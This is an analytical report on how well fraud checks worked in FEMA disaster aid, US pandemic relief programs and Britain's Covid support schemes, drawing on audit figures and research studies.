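Evidence from real payments also showed improvement. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that FEMA had paid almost nobody with an invalid or duplicate Social Security number in the 2008 disasters. GAO's *Hurricane Sandy* (2014) reports that the inspector general credited home inspections with most of the fall in improper payments since Katrina.

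### Delays for genuine applicants

GAO's investigators had little trouble applying online in 2008, but one had to call nine times over three days to reach an operator. Storm survivors without power or internet access had no easy alternative to the phone. FEMA had expected about 530,000 calls and received nearly 1.2 million. It calculated that it might need almost 11,000 call center staff after Hurricane Ike, but had only 1,378 when the storm hit.

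GAO also telephoned dozens of people who had registered for aid. About half of those it reached had had no problems. Among the others, one woman waited six weeks for an inspection that FEMA had promised within two. Another applicant said inspectors had missed five appointments. A third faxed proof of occupancy five or six times, was told each time that it had not arrived, and gave up.

Most of these delays came from poor staffing, which FEMA blamed partly on a contractor, but stricter controls made some of them worse. After Katrina, FEMA required new call center workers to pass a security screening before they started, which it said had slowed hiring. Inspections and document checks also added steps where the agency could lose a form or miss an appointment. If a survivor gave up, a fraud audit would not count that as a loss, because FEMA never made a payment.

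### How far did improper payments fall?

After Hurricane Sandy struck the Northeast in October 2012, FEMA paid more than $1.4 billion to nearly 183,000 recipients. GAO identified $39 million of this, or 2.7 percent, as potentially improper or fraudulent. It checked all the recipients against Social Security records, state prison lists and mortgage data, and looked for details that several recipients shared.

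More than half of the flagged money went to 2,610 people whose identity details did not match Social Security records or who appeared to be dead. Some of them were probably genuine applicants. FEMA reviewed 41 cases and suggested that most of the mismatches could be due to name changes after marriage or divorce. It told GAO that at least $6.1 million of the $39 million flagged was proper, though GAO could not confirm this.

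The two audits used different methods and looked for different problems, so the drop from 16 percent to 2.7 percent does not reliably measure improvement.

| | Katrina and Rita | Sandy |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Investigated a random sample of payments | Compared all recipients with other records |
| Nonexistent damaged homes | Counted | Not tested by site visits |
| Duplicate applications | Counted | Counted |
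| Overlap with private insurance | Left out | Counted if mortgage records suggested insurance |
| Stolen identities with correct details | Left out | Hard to detect by matching records |
| Share at risk | 16 percent (10–22) | 2.7 percent |

GAO called the $39 million a maximum because further investigation would probably clear some of the payments. But the figure covered only the problems GAO had searched for. Government Executive's *FEMA Paid $250 Million in Duplicate Aid to Hurricane Sandy Victims* (2015) reports that the Homeland Security inspector general later compared FEMA's records with a private insurance database. The office found that FEMA had paid about $250 million to some 29,000 people who had also received insurance money.

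The $250 million is more than six times GAO's total and about 17 percent of the aid. GAO had looked for the same problem using mortgage records and found only $2.3 million. Some of the $250 million may have paid for damage that insurance did not cover, so not all of it was necessarily improper. Even so, GAO's 2.7 percent rate was low partly because of the records it had available.

FEMA clearly became better at rejecting crude false claims between Katrina and Sandy. GAO estimated that 20,800 payments after Katrina and Rita went to people using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued, but it found only 14 after Sandy. It also found that FEMA had paid more than 1,000 applicants using prisoners' identities after Katrina, but only two prisoners after Sandy, both of whom FEMA considered eligible. The Sandy search covered fewer prisons, and FEMA paid out about a fifth as much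 aid, but these differences are too small to explain such large drops.

FEMA's check for duplicate registrations had also improved by Hurricane Sandy. The software flagged 99 percent of the 36,021 Sandy recipients who shared a Social Security number, address, phone number or bank account with someone else. It missed 203, including 125 who went undetected because they had applied in different states and FEMA treated each state's damage as a separate disaster. Staff still made mistakes after the software flagged a registration. GAO found ten people who had each received money through two registrations with the same Social Security number, and FEMA admitted that its reviewers had wrongly approved five of them.

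FEMA also continued to seek repayment of aid it had already paid out. By early September 2014, it had asked about 850 Sandy households to return $5.8 million, an average of roughly $6,800 each. Claims Journal's *FEMA Seeks Return of Close to $5.8M in Sandy Aid* (2014) notes that such cases typically involved inadvertent mistakes. By October, FEMA had requested more than $8.5 million and recovered about 8 percent of it. An honest family that had already spent the money on repairs might have struggled to repay it almost two years after the storm.

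### Identity theft in 2017

The new checks worked better against invented identities than against stolen ones. GAO had warned in 2009 that someone could steal an identity from anywhere in the country and pass FEMA's identity test.

After the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017, FEMA suspected fraud in about 200,000 of 4.7 million applications, or roughly 4 percent, according to Business Insider's *Americans lost over $306 billion last year from hurricanes and wildfires*. This figure cannot be compared with the shares of money paid after Katrina and Sandy because it is a share of applications, some of which FEMA may have stopped. The article suggests that the Equifax breach may have contributed to the suspected fraud.

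The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has warned disaster survivors that someone may already have claimed FEMA aid in their name. These survivors can lose time as well as privacy, because they have to sort out the false application while trying to get help with a damaged home.

FEMA also gave a contractor unnecessary personal information about 2.3 million people who had sought temporary housing after the 2017 disasters, Euronews (2019) reported. The inspector general said this exposed them to identity theft, but the report of the breach does not show that anyone used the data to file false claims.

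### Lost Wages Assistance

Other agencies did not adopt FEMA's practices before the pandemic. Federal News Network's *Twenty years, four agencies, one unanswered question* (2026) points out that FEMA was checking identities and addresses by 2009, yet PPP opened in 2020 without a comparable review. FEMA then launched its own pandemic program, which relied on other agencies' checks.

On August 8, 2020, President Trump ordered FEMA to help people who had lost work because of COVID-19. The program, Lost Wages Assistance, added $300 or $400 a week to unemployment benefits for up to six weeks. FEMA committed the first money within 11 days, and states spent $36.5 billion in total.

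FEMA sent the money to state unemployment agencies, as the president's order required. Claimants did not apply to FEMA. They qualified if they already received at least $100 a week in unemployment benefits and certified that they had lost work because of the pandemic. A thief whose false claim a state had approved could therefore collect the supplement without going through FEMA's identity check or a home inspection.

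DHS OIG's *FEMA Did Not Implement Controls to Prevent More than $3.7 Billion* (2022), an audit by the Homeland Security inspector general, examined 21 states that had distributed about $30 billion of the money. It found more than $3.7 billion in improper payments, about 13 percent of the total:

- $3.3 billion that the states had flagged as potentially fraudulent;
- $403 million paid to people whose required certifications the states could not produce;
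- $21.6 million paid above the program's limits, including $30,600 to one person who could have received at most $1,800.

The $403 million is poor evidence of fraud. One state accounted for $341 million of it because its regular unemployment system could not record the certifications, and many of those claimants may have been eligible. The $3.3 billion is more worrying, though it too consists of suspected rather than proven cases. It comes from only 21 states, yet it is more than twice the upper estimate of improper payments after Katrina and Rita.

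A separate DHS OIG audit, *More than $2.6 Million in Potentially Fraudulent LWA Payments* (2022), linked the payments to claims that used the identities of Homeland Security employees.

FEMA said that assessing every state's unemployment system was neither practical nor reasonable, and that it had relied on advice from the Labor Department. Its point about time is fair, since it could hardly have examined more than 50 state systems in 11 days. FEMA also called the $3.7 billion an extrapolation, but the inspector general had added up actual payment records.

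It could still have asked for a few simple protections. States had free access to a data service that could detect when someone had claimed in more than one state. Only ten of the 54 participating states and territories included it in their plans, and only four of those used it during the program. One used it consistently for all six weeks, and the auditors found no multistate claims there. One state's result cannot prove that the service worked, but requiring it would not have meant building anything new.

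FEMA could also have told states to block payments above the six-week limit. Its internal assessment two days before the launch discussed the program's effect on other disasters but did not mention fraud. Officials in 18 of the 21 states said FEMA had not discussed fraud risk with them beforehand.

In April 2020 the inspector general also reported that FEMA had made more than $3 billion in improper and potentially fraudulent home repair payments since 2003, and cautioned against relying on applicants' statements without documents. That total includes the Katrina years, so it does not show how much FEMA lost after it improved its checks. But the problem was known before the agency accepted self-certification for Lost Wages Assistance.

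After the program ended, the inspector general asked FEMA to study what had gone wrong. FEMA refused, saying it did not expect to run such a program again.

### Cash before inspection

FEMA's household program still uses identity checks and inspections, but figures in Webster's guide to FEMA aid show that the agency has typically approved payments for critical needs well before a first inspection. Most of these payments therefore probably relied on identity and address checks alone.

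This is safer than the expedited aid of 2005, when most applicants faced no identity check. But someone using a real survivor's name and address could pass, and small payments can add up when people file in bulk. In one Katrina case that Kutz described, 17 people submitted 36 registrations and received 31 expedited payments worth $62,000. They also collected $41,000 in other aid.

A visit to the home gives the victim a chance to object before FEMA pays for repairs. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, the Florida town of Belleair Shore warned residents about this kind of identity theft in *Be Alert to Fraud After Florida Hurricanes*. It told anyone who had an unexpected visit from a FEMA inspector to say that they had not applied, so that the inspector could ask FEMA to stop processing the claim.

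Inspecting homes remotely could save survivors weeks, but the inspector would no longer meet the applicant at the door. GAO's successful false claim in 2008 shows the risk. The inspector correctly found that the storm had destroyed the street, but nobody had confirmed that the house existed or that the applicant lived there. Inspectors using aerial images could make the same mistake, and photographs supplied by applicants could be fabricated with AI. A remote inspection would need a separate check of who lived at the address, and a way to contact that person other than the phone number or email on the application.

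## Which checks worked in US pandemic programs when time was short?

Identity-proofing by outside companies is the best-supported check that US agencies tried during the pandemic. It cut suspicious unemployment payments by about a quarter. Matching Social Security numbers is less work for applicants, but it can't stop a thief who has someone's correct details. Most of the other checks were sensible, but nobody measured how much fraud they prevented.

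A drop in fraud after an agency added a check is weak evidence by itself that the check worked, because demand for relief was also falling and the rules kept changing. Comparing similar payments with and without the check over the same period gives stronger evidence.

### Matching Social Security numbers

In June 2025 the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) published *Pre-Award Vetting Using Data Analytics Could Have Prevented Over $79 Billion*, which tested what a simple identity match could have caught. PRAC randomly selected 662,000 records from 67.5 million funded applications, with 256,000 each from PPP and COVID-19 EIDL and 150,000 from pandemic unemployment programs. Each record contained a name, a Social Security number and, if the program had collected it, a date of birth.

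PRAC sent the records to the Social Security Administration and asked whether each Social Security number was real, whether the name and birth date matched it, and whether its owner had died. The agency returned a code for each record without sharing its own data. The check took less than a week.

The details did not match for 23,854 records, or 3.6 percent. Most of these, 18,931, had the wrong name. Another 2,783 had the wrong birth date, 2,130 used numbers the government had never issued, and ten failed for unexplained reasons. The mismatch rate was 5.3 percent in PPP, 3.1 percent in COVID-19 EIDL and 1.6 percent in the unemployment programs.

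PRAC then used a bootstrap, a method of repeated resampling, to estimate how much money had gone to mismatched applicants overall. It drew records one at a time at random, putting each back so it could be drawn again, until it had drawn as many records as there were in the full population. It then added up the payments to mismatched applicants and repeated the process. The totals clustered around an estimate, and their spread showed how much that estimate might vary by chance.

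The estimate was between $79.41 billion and $79.54 billion, linked to more than 1.4 million Social Security numbers. That range is too narrow because each bootstrap draw contained as many records as the whole population. A standard bootstrap draws only as many records as the original sample contains, and drawing more understates the uncertainty in the totals.

PRAC may also have swapped its figures for COVID-19 EIDL and PPP. It attributes $55.8 billion to COVID-19 EIDL, $13.8 billion to PPP and $9.8 billion to unemployment benefits, but PPP was about twice the size of COVID-19 EIDL and had the higher mismatch rate.

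A bigger uncertainty is how many mismatches were false flags. PRAC found records that failed only because someone had entered the first and last names in the wrong boxes. Nicknames, misspellings and mistyped digits can also cause mismatches. PRAC could not estimate how often this happened, partly because the Social Security Administration keeps its matching rules secret. The $79 billion is therefore the amount that needed further review, and some of it went to honest applicants.

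Death records need similar care. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) left out another 11,514 sampled records that matched perfectly but belonged to people who had died by the time the Social Security Administration replied. The reply came years after most of the payments, so many of these people could have been alive when they applied. In an earlier exercise, PRAC began with 20,404 dead people's Social Security numbers from suspicious small-business applications and obtained dates of death for 15,307 of them. Comparing those dates with the application dates left 3,222 numbers with suspicious applications, and the Small Business Administration had paid out on only 305 of those, for a total of nearly $38 million.

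Even with false flags, the match would have left a manageable number of cases to review. At 15 minutes each, 1.4 million cases would take 350,000 hours, a tenth of the time needed to review every early COVID-19 EIDL application at the same pace. Rejected applications would add to the work, but the SBA and the states could have shared it.

The Social Security Administration already answers more than two billion verification requests a year, so it could probably have handled the volume. Legal agreements are slower. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) warns that new ones can take a long time to negotiate and urges agencies to sign them before the next emergency. Program rules also affect how much time there is for checks. According to PRAC, the Labor Department encouraged states to drop their usual waiting week for unemployment benefits, which left some with less time to look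 for fraud. PRAC's test took about as long as that waiting week.

The match's main limit is that a thief with the right name, number and birth date passes. This helps explain why PRAC's $9.8 billion for unemployment programs is so far below GAO's estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion. The two figures cover different programs, and GAO also counted other kinds of fraud, so their ratio is not the match's success rate. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most unemployment fraud would have passed the match.

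Asking for more details makes the match harder to pass. PPP's application form did not ask for a birth date, though filling one in would have taken applicants a few seconds, and 87 percent of PRAC's PPP records lacked one. About 95 percent of those records matched on name and number, compared with 93 percent of the PPP records that included a birth date.

### Asking applicants to prove who they are

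Between March 2020 and September 2021, 30 states hired outside companies to verify claimants' identities and catch thieves who had their victims' correct details. A claimant typically used a phone to submit a selfie and a photograph of a driver's license or passport. The companies also offered live video calls with an employee. These checks tested only identity, so someone who used their own identity but lied about losing a job could still pass.

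*Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with data on 35 million debit card transactions. It focused on 84,310 cards that had each received at least $1,000 in unemployment benefits. Software grouped cards with similar activity, using features such as the amount of benefits received and how quickly the cardholder withdrew cash.

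Two of the groups looked suspicious. Their cards received about twice as much in benefits as cards in the other groups, and more than half of their spending was cash withdrawals. In the faster group, cardholders took out cash an average of 14 hours after a payment arrived. One suspicious card received more than $20,000 in a single day.

The researchers then compared 23 states that introduced identity-proofing with 18 that did not, over the six months before and after each state's start date. Start dates ranged from September 2020 to June 2021. A national fall in demand would affect both groups, so this comparison is much better than looking at one state before and after.

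Benefits paid to suspicious cards fell by 27 percent, and the number of suspicious cards receiving benefits fell by 20 percent. The drop began immediately and reached about 40 percent in later months. Payments to ordinary cards did not fall significantly. The results were similar when the researchers changed how they grouped the cards and which states they compared.

The suspicious groups probably included some honest people, such as claimants without bank accounts who lived on cash. Some fraud on ordinary-looking cards would also have gone unnoticed. Because the study tracked payments, a small number of genuine claimants who gave up could be hard to see in the totals.

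Thieves could also have moved to states with weaker checks. USDR's *Validate Identity*, a guide from a nonprofit that lends technical experts to governments, warns that when states act separately, the slower ones are left exposed. If thieves did move, fraud would have risen in the comparison states, and the study would overstate how much identity-proofing reduced fraud nationally. But some states at first applied identity-proofing only to new claims or only to regular unemployment insurance, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of checking everyone.

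Khetan and colleagues estimate that suspicious cards received $32.7 billion nationwide, and that identity-proofing in every state from March 2020 would have saved about $9 billion. Even identity-proofing, the check with the best evidence, would have let most of the suspicious money through if its effect had stayed the same throughout the pandemic.

Most claimants finished the process within ten minutes, but introducing it could take a state much longer. American Banker's *Visa sees spike in unemployment insurance fraud on prepaid cards* reports that California announced a two-week pause in September 2020 while it installed a new tool. The pause affected 600,000 new claims and another 1 million that needed further authentication. A state that had the tool ready before an emergency could avoid that delay.

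States also had to decide whether to pay claimants before confirming their identities. Twelve states described their methods to MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, for the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned* (2022). One paid nothing until it had confirmed the claimant's identity. Another paid a minimum amount in the meantime, and a third made conditional payments but could stop them all if claims surged. The minimum payment is the best compromise for a family short of rent money because it limits both the harm from waiting and the amount a thief can steal.

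Daily claims fell sharply in one of the 12 states after it introduced identity-proofing. MITRE suggests that the checks may have deterred thieves, but honest people may also have dropped out, or fewer people may have needed help. One state's decline isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Checking income against independent records

Comparing regular unemployment insurance with PUA gives a rough test of checking income against employers' records. In the regular program, employers had already reported workers' wages to the state, but that reporting system didn't cover self-employed people. Until Congress tightened PUA's rules, self-employed applicants had to send income documents only if they wanted more than the minimum benefit, and they had 21 days to do it.

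Improper payment rates are a poor measure of fraud, though PUA's was much higher, at 35.9 percent against 21.52 percent. The debit card study gives a better comparison in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Ohio and West Virginia, where Khetan and colleagues could tell PUA payments from other unemployment benefits. Suspicious cards received 20 percent of PUA money and 13.3 percent of the other benefits. The same state agencies ran both programs, which rules out some explanations for the gap, such as one state having better computers than another.

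Wage records were only one of several differences between PUA and regular unemployment insurance. PUA was new, it served people the states had no history with, and its backdated payments made each false claim worth more. Thieves could also choose between the programs, so if PUA had required wage records, some would probably have filed regular claims instead. We therefore can't use the difference of about seven percentage points to measure how much fraud the records prevented.

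The 13.3 percent also shows that wage records left a large gap. A thief who claims in the name of someone with a job can use that person's real wage history. The early false claims in Washington State used the names of people still working for the City of Seattle. Wage records would have supported those claims, but a call to the employer would have exposed them.

These checks can be fast, but often weren't. States generally have a week to resolve doubts about eligibility before they must pay. According to ProPublica, databases repeatedly froze or slowed during the surge, and some states' mainframes could not compare so many claims with other records.

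For the self-employed, the practical alternative was to ask for documents, as Congress did for PUA in December 2020. Khetan and colleagues cite research by Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, who found that extra paperwork for second-round PPP loans reduced blatant fraud. Requiring documents probably deters people who would falsely tick a box but wouldn't forge a bank statement. It does less to stop organized groups willing to fabricate paperwork.

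Tax records are harder to fake because they come directly from the IRS. Checking applications against them can expose both made-up businesses and real ones that claimed twice their actual sales. The records are less useful for businesses too new to have filed a return.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) used tax records from the start in two programs it launched in 2021. It reported referring 0.75 percent of the money in its restaurant program to investigators as likely fraud, and 0.33 percent in its program for live-performance venues. It estimated likely fraud at 3 percent across all four pandemic programs combined.

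The two low rates are encouraging, but tax records may not be the only reason for them, since the SBA also checked applicants against Do Not Pay and commercial databases. The programs were also small, with about 101,000 restaurant awards and 13,000 venue grants, compared with more than 11 million PPP loans. Faking a concert hall is probably harder than faking work as a self-employed consultant. In COVID-19 EIDL, where staff could override a warning, some ineligible applicants still got money after the SBA began using tax records.

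### Comparing claims across states

Someone filed 40 unemployment claims under a single Social Security number, and 29 states paid. Each claim might have looked fine to the state that received it, but the repetition would have been obvious to anyone who could see them all.

The Washington Times (2022) reported that the inspector general had identified $28.9 billion in suspicious multistate payments involving 991,793 Social Security numbers, an average of about $29,000 per number. Payments involving dead people's numbers came to $139.4 million. A state with time to add only one of these checks would have had good reason to check for claims in other states first.

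States could already use the Integrity Data Hub, run by the association of state unemployment agencies, to detect when claims in different states shared information. One state told MITRE that it exchanged files with the hub every day. Another state's director thought fraud would have been much worse without the hub.

From March to October 2020, the hub flagged multistate claims 1,232,628 times. Nobody knows how many of those flags were right, because the Labor Department tracked how many claims states submitted and how many the hub flagged but did not require states to report what their investigations found.

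An August 2025 audit for DOL OIG shows how much that omission matters. In ten states and territories, the auditors examined 181 suspicious multistate claimants who had received $1.6 million. The states confirmed that $404,288, or 25 percent, was fraudulent. Only $53,824 of this involved filing in multiple states, and the rest involved other fraud, including stolen identities. Three of the ten found no fraud.

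The inspector general chose places with unusually high payments per flagged claimant, and the auditors did not check whether the states had judged the claims correctly, so we cannot conclude that 25 percent of the $28.9 billion was fraudulent. The result still shows that a repeated number can have an innocent explanation.

A match can also stop the wrong claim. If a thief files first, the victim's later application looks like the duplicate. That happened to Philip Payton, the violinist whose New York benefits stopped over a false claim in Texas. States need to investigate both claims before deciding which to stop.

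The hub works only as well as the data that states send it. California and Florida had not adopted the multistate match, and technical problems kept Texas from completing it. This weakened the check for every other state, since a thief could claim in both California and Ohio without the hub matching the claims. Many states also reported only new claims, not continuing ones. In an earlier audit, the inspector general's own analysis was more effective than the hub at finding potentially improper multistate claims.

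The problem continued after the pandemic. In June 2026, DOL OIG published the last of its four audits in the series, on claims that used federal prisoners' Social Security numbers, and again called on the Labor Department to improve its oversight of how states identify such fraud.

### Comparing different programs

Comparing what applicants told different agencies can reveal inconsistent claims. In May 2025 PRAC compared PPP borrowers with people who received federal low-income housing aid. In over 40,000 cases, the applicant had reported a much higher income to the SBA than to the housing department. Dieffenbach told Congress that the PPP loans in these cases totaled more than $860 million.

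Reporting a higher income could bring a larger PPP loan, while reporting a lower one could help someone qualify for housing aid. Comparing the two figures shows that they conflict, but not which one is false. A tenant might have invented a business to get a loan or hidden a real one to keep an apartment, or a thief might have used the tenant's identity. Both figures could also be true if the forms covered different periods.

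The comparison is therefore better used to prompt questions than to reject applications automatically. It also covers only people who used both programs. PRAC did it after the money had gone out, so there is no evidence of how quickly it would work before payment.

The SBA oversaw both PPP and COVID-19 EIDL, so it could have started by using its own data to look for the conflicting employee counts that the Texas researchers found.

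### Checking bank accounts

An agency can ask a bank whether an account belongs to the applicant, or search its own records for accounts that appear on many applications. Asking the bank can catch a thief who applies in a stranger's name and has the money sent to an account in another name. It misses accounts that thieves have opened in their victims' names, and it fails when the bank has too little customer information, which was a common problem in the COVID-19 EIDL program.

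Agencies can search for shared accounts without relying on the banks, and the search directly targets bulk filing. American Banker's suggestions for agencies include a limit on the number of unemployment accounts per card. A limit of two or three would allow for couples and families who share a card, and the agency could contact anyone over the limit before paying.

Timing matters more for account checks than for most others. Suspicious cardholders in the faster group withdrew cash within hours, so a bank that reviewed a payment the next day could be too late. Washington State's recoveries show that banks can still stop some of the money after it leaves the agency. But neither case shows how much fraud an account check prevents before payment, and there is no comparison between states like the one for identity-proofing.

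### Did fraud fall because the SBA restored its controls?

The Small Business Administration (SBA) says that 86 percent of the likely fraud in its pandemic programs came from 2020, before it restored several controls. It made the same argument in its formal reply to its inspector general, adding that lawmakers needed to know which controls had worked (SBA, 2023).

By the SBA's estimates, the larger amount of money paid in the first wave explains only part of the difference in fraud. The SBA paid $742 billion in that wave and about $455 billion from 2021 through mid-2022. Applying the 86 percent first-wave share to its $36 billion fraud estimate gives about $31 billion in the first wave, or 4.2 percent of the money paid, and $5 billion in the second, or 1.1 percent. The fraud rate therefore fell by almost three-quarters.

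The SBA's new screening surely stopped some bad payments. In 2020 the agency had paid out over 57,000 loans, worth $3.6 billion, to recipients on the Do Not Pay lists. In 2021 it blocked 174,000 PPP applications, worth $3.7 billion, that lenders had already approved. Some of those applicants may have been ineligible without having lied, and others may have been flagged by mistake.

But the applicant pool changed as well as the controls. Most COVID-19 EIDL borrowers had entered the program before the SBA began using tax records, so there were relatively few new borrowers to screen. If the SBA dates a loan increase by the original loan's approval, a fraudulent increase in 2021 on a 2020 loan would count as fraud from 2020.

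The rules had also changed by the SBA's second wave, which the agency describes as more targeted, with a preference for smaller organizations, hard-hit industries and applicants who could show losses. Narrower eligibility could have reduced fraud even without better screening.

The SBA's method of counting fraud also has a problem. In 2021, an application that set off a warning could be stopped before payment, so the loans that got through would show fewer warning signs even if some thieves had learned to avoid them. A forged document that passed the screening might also fool the person reviewing the loan later.

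The Texas researchers, who used different warning signs, found that fintechs' suspicious PPP lending rose in 2021. The SBA's overall figure is weak evidence about PPP because COVID-19 EIDL accounts for $28 billion of the agency's $36 billion estimate. The controls probably reduced fraud, particularly in COVID-19 EIDL, but the 86 percent figure makes the SBA's evidence for this look much stronger than it is. The figure also can't separate the effect of checking tax records from that of Do Not Pay, because the SBA added both to COVID-19 EIDL in April 2021.

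Loan repayments could be a better test, because someone who steals a loan has little reason to pay it back. By June 2023, borrowers had made at least one payment on 74 percent of the COVID-19 EIDL portfolio. The SBA projected that this share would reach 85.6 percent and that another 8.1 percent would fail to pay for ordinary reasons, such as a business closing. It treated the remaining 6.3 percent, about $24 billion, as possible fraud. The SBA could compare new loans approved just before and just after each control took effect. A sharp drop in borrowers who never made a payment would be much stronger evidence that the control worked than a comparison of two whole years.

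### How the checks compare

The speeds below assume that agencies have already signed data agreements and set up their systems. FEMA had some of these checks before the pandemic, but most of the large relief programs had to add them while money was going out.

| Check | Speed | What it catches | What it misses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number match | Under a week for 662,000 records | Invented people and mismatched details | Thieves with correct details; lies about eligibility | Moderate: large random sample, but an unknown share of false flags |
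| Outside identity-proofing | Within ten minutes for most claimants | Many thieves using stolen details | Real people who lie about eligibility | Strong: comparison of 41 states over time |
| Employers' wage records | Automated, with up to a week to resolve doubts | Invented jobs and false earnings | Self-employed people; stolen identities with real wage histories | Moderate: PUA did worse, but other rules also differed |
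| Tax records | Potentially fast; not measured separately | Invented businesses and inflated revenue | Businesses too new to have filed; warnings that staff override | Limited: the SBA made other changes at the same time |
| Cross-state match | Daily, if states share data | Repeated use of one identity | Claims in only one state; states that do not take part | Limited: many flags, but few known outcomes |
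| Cross-program comparison | Not measured before payment | Conflicting information | People who tell every agency the same lie | Limited: shows a conflict, not which statement is false |
| Bank account check | Potentially fast; not measured | Accounts in the wrong name or shared by many applicants | Accounts opened in victims' names | Limited: no measured effect on fraud |

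## Did other countries lose less by paying from existing records?

Britain's wage support program, which relied on payroll records, lost a smaller share of its money than American unemployment benefits did. Its advantage over Britain's own self-certified loans is harder to measure. Few other countries can be compared, because most governments never estimated their losses. Mark Cheeseman, head of Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority, told a Public Accounts Committee hearing in July 2026 that he knew of only three that had: Britain, the United States and Canada (*Work of the COVID Counter-Fraud Commissioner*, 2026).

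Britain is the most useful case because the same government paid relief both ways in the same months.

### Records or a signature

The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme (CJRS), usually called furlough, paid employers most of the wages of staff they kept on without work. Employers could claim only for people whose pay they had already reported to HMRC, the British tax authority, so a company could not invent 20 employees in April and claim for them in May.

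The Self-Employment Income Support Scheme (SEISS) paid self-employed people up to five grants each. HMRC used past tax returns to decide who could apply and how much they would get, so claimants could not raise their grants by exaggerating their earlier profits.

Bounce Back Loans relied on turnover figures that applicants reported themselves. A small business could borrow up to a quarter of its annual turnover, to a maximum of £50,000. Commercial banks made the loans and the government guaranteed them in full. Banks had to run their standard identity and fraud checks but did not have to see evidence of turnover. Ross and Kehoe (2026), in *Boris Johnson’s government was warned a Covid loan scheme was vulnerable*, report that banks issued around 800,000 loans in the first month and that many businesses had the money within days.

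Using records did not make the wage scheme slower. It opened on April 20, 2020, a month after the government announced it, and HMRC aimed to pay within six working days of a claim. The loans opened two weeks later, and the self-employed waited longest, until May 13.

| | CJRS | SEISS | Bounce Back Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Payroll records | Past tax returns | Applicant's statement |
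| Opened (2020) | April 20 | May 13 | May 4 |
| Total paid or lent | £69.2 billion | £28.1 billion | £46.5 billion |
| Average | £5,887 per job | £9,700 per person | About £31,000 per loan |
| Estimated error and fraud | £3.5 billion | £1.5 billion | Up to £2.8 billion |
| Share of the money | 5.1 percent | 5.2 percent | Up to 6 percent |

The averages for the two HMRC schemes come from the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022). They also show that one successful lie to a bank could bring in several times as much as a false claim for one worker.

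### Why the loss rates look so similar

On these figures, paying from records seems to have made little difference. But the rates measure different things.

HMRC's rates combine fraud with honest mistakes, and mistakes account for more than half of the total. HMRC's *Error and fraud in the COVID-19 schemes* (2023) divides the losses by cause. Applying those shares to the amounts lost gives fraud of about 2.2 percent in the wage scheme and 2.4 percent in the self-employed scheme. According to the UK government's *COVID-19 loan guarantee schemes repayment data* (2025), lenders flagged £1.88 billion of the £46.48 billion in Bounce Back Loans as suspected fraud, or 4 percent, which excludes any fraud they missed.

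The loans therefore seem to have attracted nearly twice as much fraud per pound. The comparison is rough because HMRC relied partly on an expert panel to separate fraud from error, and some of the borrowers lenders suspected may be innocent.

HMRC also measured the wage scheme more thoroughly than anyone measured the loans. It audited random samples of claims and adjusted for problems that auditors would probably miss. Cheeseman told the committee that the loan, grant and equipment estimates had left out some areas of risk, which is why an independent panel considered them too low. The loan controls were particularly poor at detecting borrowers who had inflated their turnover or spent the money on themselves. Measuring the loans better would probably widen the gap between them and the wage scheme.

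Repayment also complicates the comparison. If someone lies to get a loan and then repays it, the fraud drops out of the loss estimate, while an honest borrower can go bankrupt and cost the government the full amount. Ross and Kehoe put the cost of the loans to taxpayers at £11.9 billion so far, most of it for companies that failed. Nobody has to repay a properly claimed furlough grant, so the wage scheme cost far more overall even though it lost less to fraud.

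The contrast with the United States is clearer, because Britain's wage scheme lost a smaller share than American unemployment benefits did, even if all its errors are counted as fraud. HMRC's highest estimate for the wage scheme is 7.8 percent for fraud and error combined, while GAO estimates 11 to 15 percent for fraud alone in the American benefits.

Payroll records don't fully explain that, since thieves using workers' names got past the wage records in regular American unemployment insurance. In Britain, employers made the claims through online tax accounts they already had, so a thief with a list of workers' names had no simple way to collect. HMRC also had about 1.3 million employers to monitor instead of tens of millions of individual claimants.

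### The duplicate check on Bounce Back Loans

Each business could have only one Bounce Back Loan. At first, a bank could not check whether an applicant had already borrowed from another. Cifas, a British fraud prevention service, could compare applications across lenders, but the government brought it in late.

Tom Hayhoe, the government's Covid Counter-Fraud Commissioner, gives the dates in HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025). Banks could use the check from June 2, 2020. The government made it mandatory on June 25 but gave lenders no guidance until September 25, and no contract required them to carry it out. By the time Cifas was involved, about two-thirds of the money had gone out. A warning for inactive companies came in July, after 69 percent of the money had gone out.

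The state-owned British Business Bank, which ran the scheme, estimated that up to 2.3 percent of approved applications were multiples. If these were of average size and arrived at a constant rate, up to £700 million would have been paid out on them before the check existed. Hayhoe similarly concluded that starting the check earlier could have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds in fraud and error.

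A search for duplicates would still have left most of the estimated loss, because it does not test whether the turnover figure is true. Steven Brookes, a Cornish businessman banned from running companies, took out six loans totaling £300,000 for five companies in his wife's name. Ross and Kehoe report that he inflated the turnover each time and spent the money on school fees, an Audi and a trip to Disneyland. A check for repeat borrowing by one company would have missed most of those loans. He was sentenced to three years in prison in 2026.

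HMRC's records could have exposed some inflated figures, at least for businesses that had filed returns. But another part of government guaranteed the loans without that information. The banks could not see HMRC's records, and small companies do not have to publish their profit and loss accounts.

On May 2, 2020, two days before the loans opened, the head of the British Business Bank sent the business secretary a formal notice of concern about self-certification, warning that organized criminals might abuse the scheme. Ministers ordered the scheme to go ahead. The department did not begin a full fraud risk assessment until October.

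The British Business Bank has since defended its record, saying that fraud measures "consistent with the self-certification design" were in place from the start. This defense is fair but narrow. The design was the main weakness, but the bank did not choose it and had objected to it.

### Was the full guarantee to blame?

Self-certification may not be the only cause of the losses on the loans. As with PPP, the full guarantee also gave lenders little reason to check applications closely.

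Officials insisted that banks would not have lent without the full guarantee. Hayhoe was skeptical, and told the committee that former senior bankers were surprised by it. Smaller lenders had the highest default rates, and one appeared to use the loans to win business customers.

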